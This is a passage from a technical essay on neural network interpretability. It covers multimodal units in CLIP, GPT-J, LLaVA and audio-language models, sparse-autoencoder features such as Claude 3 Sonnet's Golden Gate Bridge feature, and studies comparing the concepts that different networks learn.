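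The case for concepts that arise from the world is therefore much better for *face* and *animal* than for the subjects that made CLIP's units famous. Spider-Man falls somewhere between, because his costume looks much the same in films and comics, so a network might learn to group those pictures without captions, but his secret identity is something people tell one another. To find out how much the captions contributed, researchers could train two networks of the same design on the same pictures, one with captions and one without, and look for a Spider-Man unit in both. If the network without captions had a unit that fired for photographs and drawings of him but not for his written name, the captions would explain only the link to the name. If it had no such unit, the captions might also have linked his different appearances.

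## Neurons that respond to pictures in a language model trained on text

CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together, so its neurons can't show whether networks trained separately on pictures and on text would form matching concepts. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a system that combines GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an image encoder trained only on pictures. They compare this setup to a question William Molyneux asked John Locke in 1688, whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects she knew by touch. Researchers who tested this in 2011 found that newly sighted people couldn't do so immediately but learned to within days.

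### How GPT-J received pictures

The set-up came from *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), and it handles a picture in three steps:

1. BEIT divides the picture into 196 patches and turns each one into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. A linear layer converts each list into 4,096 numbers, the length GPT-J uses for a token (a word or piece of a word). Every new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.
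3. GPT-J takes in the 196 lists as if they were tokens, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues with a caption.

Only the linear layer was trained on captioned pictures, while the weights of GPT-J and BEIT stayed fixed. Even so, the captions were about as good as those from the same set-up with CLIP instead of BEIT as the image encoder.

### Finding the units

Schwettmann and colleagues looked at 16,384 units in each of GPT-J's 28 layers. When one of these units fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its output weights, to the list that GPT-J is keeping for that patch or token. To estimate how much a unit contributed to the first noun in a caption, they calculated

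score = z × ∂y/∂z

where z is the unit's value at one patch and y is the strength of GPT-J's preference for that noun. The derivative ∂y/∂z measures how much y would rise if z rose slightly, so the product estimates how much y would fall if z were zero. They call this a rough heuristic, but it needs only one backward pass through the network to score every unit.

To find out which words a unit promotes, Schwettmann and colleagues put its output weights through GPT-J's final step, which normally turns numbers into word probabilities. Unit 2019 in layer 14 promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". A unit in layer 12 promotes "swimming", "fishes" and "water", and fires most strongly for the parts of pictures that contain water.

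Most of the 100 top-scoring units for each picture were in layers 5 to 10. About half promoted mainly English words, and the rest promoted mainly punctuation, word fragments and the like. The words fitted the pictures only slightly better than chance. The best unit for each picture averaged 23.4 on a CLIP-based measure of how well text fits a picture, compared with 21.7 for shuffled pairings. GPT-J's full captions scored 23.6.

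The units also responded to the part of the picture that showed the object. The team marked the patches where a unit's activation was in its top 5 per cent and compared them with outlines of the objects. In all 12 categories tested, the units matched the outlines better than random units from the same layers. In eight example pictures, the overlap (IoU) between the object and the averaged response of the top units ranged from 0.13 to 0.68. These scores cover only pictures that contain the object, so a unit that also fired on other pictures would score just as well. In a separate test on ten ImageNet categories, units chosen for one category were most active for pictures in that category.

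### What ablation did to the captions

Switching off the 6,400 top-scoring units, about 1.4 per cent of the total, lowered the probability of the original noun by 80 per cent on average. Switching off 6,400 random units from the same layers left it largely unchanged.

Removing 100 units changed the caption "A man and his horse" to "the soldiers on the road." The caption "a dog with a cat" became "a lion and a lioness" after 400 units were removed and "a tiger" after 3,200. Removing the same numbers of random units changed neither caption. GPT-J seems to have retained rough information about the subject after losing the details.

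These results show that the units have a functional role as a group, but they provide little evidence about any one unit. GPT-J still produced one caption, about a cake with a message written on it, after 400 of the units were removed. Random units are also a weak comparison, because many of them may contribute nothing to any caption. A stricter test would be to remove the units that matter for *cake* and check whether GPT-J could still write about horses.

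### A concept or a word?

GPT-J learned from text and its weights never changed afterward, so pictures cannot have shaped its units. But the linear layer learned from captioned pictures, and it determines which pictures excite which units. GPT-J must therefore already have had units that promote words about horses, and BEIT must have represented horses in a way that a weighted sum could connect to those units.

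*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* proposed a stronger claim, that the two kinds of model represent concepts equivalently, apart from a linear transformation. Good captions are only limited evidence for this, because a linear layer with 1,024 inputs can map up to 1,024 independent directions to whatever outputs training requires. It could therefore connect a few hundred categories correctly even if the two models arranged them quite differently.

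The units may reflect a concept of horses that GPT-J learned from text and that pictures can now activate. Alternatively, they may only translate a visual signal into a suitable word. In that case, the units match human vocabulary, which GPT-J learned from human writing, but they need not represent a concept that GPT-J uses for anything else.

A still simpler explanation is that the linear layer translates the image into the word "horse", which GPT-J then reads. To test this, Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the five tokens closest to each list the layer produced. For one patch of a photograph of a snowboarder, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Tokens found this way averaged 19.17 on the CLIP scale, no better than the 19.22 for random lists. The layer's output therefore doesn't yet correspond to the object's name, and the link to words forms inside GPT-J, but this is consistent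 with both readings. The test could also miss information that isn't close to any single token. The layer's output must contain some information about the object, or GPT-J could not describe it.

The words that the units promote are some evidence that a unit is linked to more than a single word. "Ponies" and "ridden" are related to "horses" by subject, not spelling. Together, the promoted words look more like the topics to which Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's units than like a concept with clear boundaries, and many are only loosely connected to the picture. For one photograph, the five highest-scoring units promoted words about animals, birds, aircraft, boats and insects.

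The method favours units that turn images into words, because it selects units for their effect on a noun in the model's caption. Schwettmann and colleagues inferred each unit's link to language from its output weights. They did not test whether a unit that responds to pictures of horses also fires when GPT-J is given text about horses, whereas the Halle Berry cell was shown to respond to both her picture and her written name.

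### Rewriting the word

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for similar units in LLaVA and in InstructBLIP, another model that can discuss pictures. They scored each unit by its direct push towards a word:

score = a × (w · v)

Here a is the unit's activation just before the model produces the word, w is its output weights, and v is the list of numbers the final step uses for that word. The score leaves out the unit's effects through later layers. This omission probably helps explain why Pan's units were mostly in the higher layers, close to the output, while Schwettmann's were in the first half of GPT-J.

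For a photograph of a church, one LLaVA unit promoted "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", and another promoted "religious" and "Catholic". The first unit is therefore not specific to one spelling or language. Pan and colleagues also report that the words their units promote resemble the noun in the caption more closely than the words promoted by units found with Schwettmann's method. This comparison is nearly circular, because Pan and colleagues' score ranks units by how strongly they promote that noun.

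A fairer test is whether the same units rank in the top 100 for different pictures of the same thing. Across five pictures that shared a noun, the share of top units common to all five was more than 20 per cent in LLaVA and mostly over 40 per cent in InstructBLIP. With Schwettmann's method, it was mainly under 10 per cent in LLaVA and under 30 per cent in InstructBLIP. Some units recur, but usually more than half of the top 100 depend on the particular picture.

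Pan and colleagues then added random noise to the output weights of the top five units for each noun in a caption about a tree. LLaVA still wrote a recognisable description when the noise was in the units for "leaves" or "sky", but left out the word. It wrote gibberish when the noise was in the units for "tree" or "branches". Noise in five random units changed nothing, but those units may have been inactive, in which case their output weights would have had no effect anyway.

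They also edited the units to promote a different word, adjusting w by gradient descent to favour the new word over the old one, with a penalty for large changes. After they replaced "bird" with "cat" using one photograph, LLaVA described a bird in another photograph as "a cat sitting in a puddle of water". Its caption for a waterfall didn't change.

The edits favour the translation reading for these late units. Changing w alters what a unit promotes but not what makes it fire, so the word can change while the model's response to the picture stays the same. InstructBLIP originally described one photograph as "a white cat sleeping in a tree". After edits, it produced "a white clock sleeping in a tree" and "a white computer sleeping in a tree", as though only the cat's name had changed. Sometimes the rest of the caption changed to suit the new noun, as with LLaVA's "a white iPhone lying on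 a tree stump". But a language model's earlier words influence its later ones, so the caption could have adapted to "iPhone" without any change in how the model processed the picture.

### Units shared by sound and text

In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the neurons written input. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which each combine an audio encoder with a language model first trained on text. The models had to identify a speaker's emotion, gender or language, or the animal making a sound.

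For a label such as *angry*, the team recorded each unit's average activation for clips of angry voices and, separately, for sentences such as "The speaker feels angry." They subtracted the unit's average for the other labels from each of these averages to filter out units that are active for everything. They listed the units with the highest differences for sound and for text, usually 100 or 200 of each, and called the units on both lists cross-modal concept neurons.

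In Qwen2.5-Omni, about 79 of the 200 units on an animal's sound list were also on its text list. When the animals didn't match, as with the sound of a dog and sentences about a cat, the lists shared about 34 units. Two random lists would share almost none, so much of the overlap reflects the general subject, but some of it is specific to the animal.

To test whether the models use these units, Lin and colleagues set growing numbers of them to zero. They recorded how many it took to lower accuracy on a task by more than a tenth of its original value, and how many to do the same to the other three tasks:

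| Units chosen for | Qwen2.5-Omni: this task / others | Audio Flamingo 3: this task / others | DeSTA2.5-Audio: this task / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 5,862 / 180,203 | 10,336 / 26,763 |
| Animal | 1,745 / 36,014 | 984 / 123,275 | 5,973 / 5,973 |
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 74,073 / 251,664 | 317 / 93,948 |
| Language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 19,538 / 102,782 | 5,430 / 5,430 |

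In ten of the 12 cases, performance on the task itself fell first, although the gender result for Audio Flamingo 3 held in only 39 per cent of repeated samples of the test questions. Switching off random units did far less damage. Switching off the units most specific to sound did about as much damage as switching off those shared with text, so being shared with text doesn't make a unit especially important.

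The models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, so the damage can't come merely from making the word "angry" harder to produce. It could come from making the word harder to read in the question, because these units also respond to text. When the team switched units off only while Qwen2.5-Omni processed the sound, it took 12,804 units to impair emotion recognition, up from 1,618. The effect was still specific to emotion but much weaker.

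Lin and colleagues also replaced each emotion word with a synonym, such as "furious" for "angry". The synonyms selected largely the same units in Qwen2.5-Omni, and switching those units off did nearly as much harm. The units therefore respond to more than a particular word. But any language model represents "furious" and "angry" similarly, so a harder test would be to use a description of someone slamming a door that doesn't name the emotion.

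In another experiment, the team shifted the shared units' activations towards their values for text about a chosen label. With "happy" as the label, Qwen2.5-Omni gave that answer for every silent clip, compared with 20 per cent of clips without the shift and at most 45 per cent when the team shifted random units instead. The units clearly influence the answer, but silent clips contain no emotional sound, so units that merely promote the answer "happy" would produce the same result.

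GPT-J was a useful case because it stayed fixed, but training on sound changed the language models in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, which could have created the shared units. Of the three models, only DeSTA2.5-Audio kept its language model fixed, and its results were the weakest overall. Pushing its shared units worked significantly better than pushing random ones for only seven of 24 labels, compared with 18 and 17 for the others. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of any speech, which may explain why it could still identify languages without these units. The transcripts can't explain the result for animals, since 94 per cent of those clips had none. For gender, switching off just 317 units impaired recognition, but pushing the units towards "male" or "female" worked no better than pushing random ones.

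## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and other learned directions

If a network spreads a concept over many units, as Qwen2.5-Omni seems to do with emotions, it is better to look for a feature direction than a single unit. A feature direction is a weighted combination of units that researchers treat as one feature. Sparse autoencoders learn these directions from the network's activations, so nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand.

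### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder learns to copy each list of activations, x, from the network under study as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the copy, b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that feature in this input. The autoencoder computes each f as a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, and turns negative totals into zero. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

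loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours using few features at a time, and λ sets how much it counts. (This version assumes that every direction has length 1.)

The earlier example of superposition, with *cat*, *car* and *tree* packed into two units, shows what the penalty does. The three directions were (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Suppose an autoencoder has learned them, with b = 0 and λ = 0.1, and receives the activations for a cat, (0.5, 0.87):

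| Rewritten as | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 cat + 1 car + 1 tree | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 cat | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 cat | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

The mixture of all three features copies the activations perfectly, but its loss is four times that of the cat feature alone. The penalty also makes the loss slightly lower when the cat feature has a strength of 0.95 instead of 1. This underestimate, called shrinkage, is a known flaw of the method.

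A larger autoencoder might learn a misleading feature. A picture of a cat and a car together gives the activations (1, 0), and describing them as one cat plus one car adds a penalty of 0.2. With a fourth direction, (1, 0), the penalty would be only 0.1. If such pictures were common, training could produce a feature for "cat and car together" even though the network had stored the two separately. Training favors features that describe the activations with a low penalty, so showing that the network itself uses those features requires other evidence.

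### The bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized language model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token, and the autoencoders' copies of the activations captured at least 65 per cent of the variation. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

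One feature in the largest autoencoder fires for references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To see whether it depended on English, the team gave Sonnet the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. This feature had the highest average activation of any feature for each sentence. The Russian and Vietnamese names for the bridge are translations, so they don't resemble the English name in spelling or sound.

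The feature also responds to photographs of the bridge. Some features were active for almost any picture, so the researchers excluded those that also fired for a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining features, the bridge feature was the most active for a picture of the bridge. The autoencoder was trained only on activations for text, so it can't have created the link between text and pictures. In Sonnet, text about the bridge and a picture of it must both move the activations in the same direction.

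Sonnet accepts pictures, and its training presumably connected them to descriptions people wrote, as CLIP's did. The feature's response to pictures is therefore different from a text-only model recognising a bridge. The team chose the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. These examples show that the feature can respond to the bridge in a picture, but not how reliably it does so.

### How specific the feature is

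To check the label, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of the feature and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the text at each one fitted the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Text that activated the feature strongly almost always fitted. Weaker activations came from text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, and the weakest came from unrelated text. Weak activations are by far the most common, so by these scores a typical text that activates the feature seems to have nothing to do with the bridge.

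Templeton and colleagues reply that very weak activations probably mean little and that the strongest ones have the most effect on what Sonnet writes. That is reasonable, but it addresses only false alarms, most of which a high threshold would remove. Gale and colleagues' standard for a detector also includes misses, and nobody has counted the bridge feature's misses. Templeton and colleagues say they found it difficult to measure how reliably a feature responds to text about its subject, and they offer the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

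The scores also depend on the judgement of another language model, although the team checked some of them by hand. A second test relied less on that judgement. For 100 random features and 100 random units, Opus wrote an explanation from some examples and then used it to predict activations on unseen text. The predictions were better for the features. This test is harder than asking whether a label seems to fit, because a vague explanation predicts badly, but it still favours whatever a language model can easily describe. People on the team examined another 50 of each and also found the features easier to interpret, since the units typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

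The features also do not simply duplicate individual units. Eighty-two per cent of the features that the team sampled from the smallest autoencoder had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in an earlier layer.

### What happened when researchers forced it on

To force a feature on, the researchers split Sonnet's activations at each token into the autoencoder's approximate copy and the remainder. They set the feature to a fixed value in the copy, added the remainder back and ran the later layers as usual.

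When Anthropic set the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then put a version of the model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would suggest spending ten dollars on the toll to drive across the bridge, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

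These values are far outside the feature's normal range. Templeton and colleagues typically needed such values to get interesting results, perhaps because related features are normally active together and the researchers were changing only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, Sonnet usually produced nonsense. The experiment shows what an exaggerated signal does, but the signal's role at normal strength could be smaller or different.

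The feature meets Freiesleben's coactivation condition fairly well when it is strongly active, but it meets the functional condition only in part. Manipulating the feature changed the output in a way that fits the concept. However, the team does not report setting it to zero and asking Sonnet about the bridge, so it is unclear whether the feature is necessary. The words "The Golden Gate Bridge" also activate features for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for the word "bridge" and for the names of particular bridges, and these might compensate if the feature were set to zero.

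Freiesleben's example of a concept was addition, and Sonnet has a feature that roughly matches it. The feature fires on the name of a computer function that adds its inputs, but not on one that multiplies them. It even fires for a function that calls another function to do the adding. When the researchers forced the feature on and asked for the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet output 3, with an explanation that the function returned the sum. The feature therefore affects more than the choice of a word, although this evidence too comes from forcing a feature on.

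In another experiment, the team did remove features. They asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, set each active feature to zero in turn, and measured how far Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features that mattered most represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for California and Los Angeles hardly mattered. This result comes closer to meeting the functional condition, because each feature contributed where its concept was relevant and not elsewhere. But the researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

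### Do untrained networks have such features?

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on networks with random weights and also got features that looked interpretable. Like Baek's face-selective units in untrained image networks, these features show that a coherent set of examples is poor evidence that a network learned a concept through training.

The objection is strong against the comparison of 100 features with 100 units, because Templeton and colleagues did not include an autoencoder trained on a random copy of Sonnet. It is weaker against the bridge feature, because there is no reason to expect a Greek sentence about the bridge and a photograph of it to move a random network's activations in the same direction. A random network also cannot write, so forcing a feature on in one could not produce sensible text about bridges.

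### Different autoencoders, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoder training runs learn different features, which counts against treating the features as a list of the network's own concepts. The three autoencoders for Sonnet also learned different features, although they differ in size. A San Francisco feature in the smallest one splits into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger autoencoders have a group of earthquake features near the bridge feature, and the smallest has no counterpart. OpenAI found no San Francisco unit in CLIP, but the number of San Francisco features found in Sonnet depends on the autoencoder size researchers choose.

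One reply is that Sonnet contains far more features than any of these autoencoders can hold, so each run finds a different subset. The study of Sonnet gives this some support. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but only about 60 per cent of them had a feature in the largest autoencoder. Concepts that appeared more often in text were much more likely to have one. The researchers estimate that an autoencoder would need about a billion features in use to capture a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, and they suspect that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features.

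If that reply is right, separate runs should agree more as autoencoders get larger. The "cat and car together" direction suggests another explanation, which is that some features exist because they let the autoencoder describe its input with fewer active features. Both explanations could be true, and either way, a missing feature is weak evidence that the network lacks a concept. But the disagreement between runs doesn't undermine the evidence from interventions on the addition and California features.

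### Curves that no unit detects

The curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1 are a good test of the method because they are well studied and leave gaps between some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders on activations for ImageNet photographs and tested the resulting features with drawn curves like those Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known units. Others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps, which no single unit detected cleanly.

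Unit 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, so it is a small version of the cat-and-car problem. The autoencoder decomposed it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. This fits the view that the unit combines two detectors, but it also shows that the decomposition depends on the penalty's weight, λ, which the researcher chooses.

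Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim to have measured how common they are. The autoencoders for 3b covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, and later experiments showed that many features spread across several branches. Gorton trained a preliminary autoencoder on layer 4e, which contains the cat-and-car unit, but reports only how its features are distributed across the branches. Whether that unit splits into *cat* and *car* therefore remains untested.

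### Measuring whether a feature has one subject

Most labels for features rest on someone's opinion of a set of examples. Pach and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, replaced that opinion with a calculation, which they call the monosemanticity score:

1. Run a large set of images through the network and rescale the unit's activations to lie between 0 and 1.
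2. For every pair of images, calculate how similar they are to DINOv2, the network that Meta trained without captions. The measure is the cosine of the angle between DINOv2's two outputs.
3. Average these similarities, weighting each pair by the product of the unit's activations for the two images.

Image pairs count most when both images strongly activate the unit, so a unit that fires only for similar images gets a high score. A unit that fired for close-up photographs of koalas scored 0.9.

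In the CLIP layers tested, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best feature scored 1.00 in an autoencoder with 64 times as many features as the layer had units. The best of so many features would tend to score higher by luck, so autoencoders with as many features as the layer had units give a fairer comparison. Their best features scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. In the last layer, about 90 per cent of the features did better than the original units. A heavier emphasis on sparsity raised the scores but made the autoencoder's copies of the activations less accurate. An autoencoder captured 31 per cent of the variation in the activations with one active feature per image, and 75 per cent with 50.

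To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people pairs of image sets, each containing the 16 images that most activated one unit or feature. They asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two scores were close and 94 per cent when they were far apart.

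The score is a fair measure of whether images look alike to people, but it is less suitable for CLIP's best-known units. A feature that fired for Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and print would probably score badly, because DINOv2 is unlikely to represent a costume and a printed word as similar. The human check has the same limit, and it used only the most strongly activating images.

The interventions are better evidence about concepts. The team put an autoencoder between CLIP's image encoder and the language model in LLaVA, then gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they turned up a feature for pencils, the poem took on attributes of a pencil and eventually mentioned nothing else. In a larger test, they forced on 1,000 features, one at a time, and asked LLaVA to say in one word what the white picture showed. They used CLIP to compare each answer with the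 images that most activated the feature. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of pictures and category names averaged 0.185, and correct pairs averaged 0.283.

Setting a feature to a negative value can remove an object from LLaVA's description. When the researchers did this with a laptop feature, LLaVA first called the laptop a computer monitor and then left it out, while still mentioning the pencil holder beside it. The functional condition requires this kind of selective loss, but the researchers show it for only two objects. A negative value also does more than remove the feature, since the autoencoder never produces negative values itself.

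### Sorting features into words, pictures and both

None of this shows how many features respond to the same subject in both text and pictures. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, tried to count them in LLaVA-NeXT, a later model of the LLaVA family. For each of the first 5,000 of an autoencoder's 131,072 features, they found the five examples whose pictures activated it most and the five whose text activated it most. A larger model, LLaVA-72B, then labeled each set of five if it could find a shared subject. They counted a feature as multimodal if its two labels were similar enough in meaning, as measured by CLIP and by ALIGN, another model trained to match pictures with text.

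By this method, 2,291 features were textual, 470 were visual and 132 were multimodal. The last number depends heavily on what counts as similar. Of the 249 features that had both labels, the number that passed varied with the threshold:

| Similarity required | Multimodal features |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 223 |
| 0.80 (the threshold used) | 132 |
| 0.90 | 23 |

At 0.80, the multimodal features are fewer than 3 per cent of the 5,000. Even that might be too many, because LLaVA-72B didn't label the two forms independently. It received each masked picture with the question and answer about it, and each text with its picture, so the two labels could agree because of this shared context. Lanza and colleagues checked the textual labels for visual bias by having a text-only language model use them to predict which sentences activated a feature. It did about as well as with labels from text-only studies.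 This result supports the textual labels, but not their agreement with the visual ones.

The visual labels are less reliable. When Lanza and colleagues used CLIP to rank all the labels by how well they matched each label's images, the right label came first only 45 per cent of the time and in the top five 79 per cent of the time. The figures for an earlier method were 15 and 31 per cent. CLIP and ALIGN helped both to define the multimodal group and to check the labels, so any weakness they share would affect the whole result.

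Features like the Golden Gate Bridge one may therefore be a small minority, at least in this layer of this model. But the count could miss shared concepts, because a network might use one feature for pictures of bridges and another for text about them, and combine the two in a later layer.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

All these labels are based on the inputs that activate a feature. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens, which starts instead from the words that an internal state tends to make a language model produce. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) describes this method and extends it to models that accept pictures.

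The lens works in three steps. Researchers first calculate how a tiny change in each number at an intermediate layer would change the numbers at the last layer. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They then average the tables over many positions and inputs, which leaves the layer's general effect on later outputs and reduces effects peculiar to one sentence. Finally, they multiply an intermediate state h by the averaged table J and apply the model's usual last step to score every word w in its vocabulary:

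score(w) = uᵥ · norm(Jh), where v = w

Here uᵥ is the model's list of numbers for that word, and "norm" rescales the result as the model normally does. If "bicycle" ranks near the top, the researchers count the concept as readable from that state. When Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the words that GPT-J's units promote, they skipped the layers between those units and the output, whereas the lens includes an average of what those layers do.

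Huang and Wang made one lens for the image encoder and another for the language model. Both lenses rank the same words, so the researchers could look for *bicycle* in a patch of a photograph before the model combined it with a question, and again just before the model answered. They report that they could read objects, colours and materials from picture patches, and that the question changed which concepts they could read later. They first had to subtract an average state for ordinary photographs, because otherwise mostly the same uninformative words ranked highest for every picture.

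The shared vocabulary makes this weaker evidence of a shared concept than it may seem. The lens turns every state into a ranking of words, so a visual concept that has no word could only show up as other words. A word that the lens shows may also have no effect on the answer.

Huang and Wang therefore changed the parts of the internal states that corresponded to a concept, and found that this could redirect answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning. This is evidence that the states hold more than a name ready for output, because answers that depended on other facts about the object should have stayed the same if only the name had changed. Pan and colleagues' edits to LLaVA, by contrast, could plausibly have changed only the name. The effects in Huang and Wang's work were generally stronger when they represented a concept by a set of related words rather than by its name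 alone.

They also trained a model to connect pictures with language and applied their measures at different stages of training. Concepts became readable early, but the model became reliable at selecting the concept relevant to a question only later. A method that found concepts in any network, trained or not, should not have produced this pattern, so the result partly addresses Heap and colleagues' concern. But because the model learned to connect pictures with language, the shared concepts may depend a good deal on human descriptions.

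## Whether networks agree with one another and with people

A network could have one feature that closely matches the Golden Gate Bridge and thousands of others that match nothing people have a word for. To find out whether its concepts generally resemble ours, researchers have to compare whole sets of concepts. They have compared networks with other networks and with people, and the two comparisons don't always produce the same result.

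### How to match the units of two networks

If two networks start from different random weights, unit 12 in one has no special relation to unit 12 in the other. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, therefore looked for pairs of units that rise and fall together. They trained four networks much like AlexNet on ImageNet. The four differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies ended up within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The team ran the same photographs through two networks at a time and calculated the correlation between each unit in one and each unit in the same layer of the other:

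r = average of (a − μₐ)(b − μ_b) ÷ (σₐ × σ_b)

Here a and b are the two units' activations at the same position in the same photograph, μₐ and μ_b are their averages, and σₐ and σ_b are their standard deviations. The result is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, which can differ between networks.

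Many units had no good partner, even when several units were allowed to share one:

| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 63% |
| Fourth | 92% |
| Fifth | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. The networks agreed most in the first layer, where units typically respond to edges and colours, and much less in the fifth, where Zhou and Khosla's team had found object detectors in a similar network.

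A unit in one network may have no match in another even when both networks represent the same feature. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces and the other five, leaving one unmatched. To allow for this, they predicted each unit's activity from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. An average of 4.7 units gave a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the later layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things there or the fitting had failed.

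### What very different networks share

Li's networks had the same design, training pictures and task, so any of these could explain their agreement. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) compared eight image models that had much less in common. One was trained with category labels, one was a CLIP model, three were trained on pictures without labels or captions, and three were generative adversarial networks.

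The team had a generator produce 1,600 pictures and ran them through the other five models. They kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five closest matches, and kept a generator's unit only if it had such a pairing in every model they were comparing. They then grouped units with the same function, which typically left about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone.

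This is better evidence of convergence than anything in CLIP alone, because labels and captions can't explain why the three models trained without them have a unit for hands. But 50 concepts are few for models with thousands of units each. The team also drew each example from pictures of one kind of thing, such as a single breed of dog, so two units that both respond to a Briard's tongue might respond differently to other pictures. Even for tongues the match was imperfect, since in one picture units in two models fired where the tongue would normally be, although it wasn't visible. *Rosetta Neurons* acknowledges that a method based on correlation can pick up such coincidences.

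A follow-up examined how the number of shared units changes with size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models with up to 30 billion weights and image models with up to 5 billion. This time each unit had to be the other's single closest match, though the match did not have to be close. The number of shared units followed the formula

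shared units = c × Nᵅ

where N is the number of units in the model, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60 per cent. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with size.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with a version of superposition. The features most useful to a network have their own units, which are easy to match across networks. The other features share units, in combinations that differ between networks. The formula follows if the usefulness of features falls off as a power of their rank. The explanation fits the counts, but it assumes this decline in usefulness.

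It also predicts that as networks grow, shared units should become more specific to a single subject while the others continue to respond to several. GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts pictures, classified units as having a single subject or not, based on each unit's top 20 images. In larger CLIP models, it classified more of the shared units and fewer of the others as having a single subject. This may help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found randomly chosen units no easier to interpret in larger networks. However, the classifications are limited because top images show only a unit's strongest responses.

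One shared unit passed a harder test. The unit, from the language model Pythia, fired for JavaScript code. The team used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a separate collection of code in several programming languages, specifying only how much code to select. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that false alarms and misses both lower from a maximum of 1. Another unit that fired for JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for a random selection. This is a single example, and the team chose it.

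### One Australia, several Africas

The CLIP models that Goh and colleagues studied had much the same training data, but they did not all have units for the same concepts. Every model had a unit for Donald Trump and one for Australia, but not every model had one for the United Kingdom. Frequency in the training data doesn't seem to explain this fully. Goh and colleagues suggest that a concept is less likely to get its own unit when a unit for a broader concept can cover it. In models without a UK unit, a Europe unit seemed to cover the UK, whereas Australia is both a country and a continent and has no similar broader concept. Some models had a single unit for Africa, while RN50x4 had three for different parts of it.

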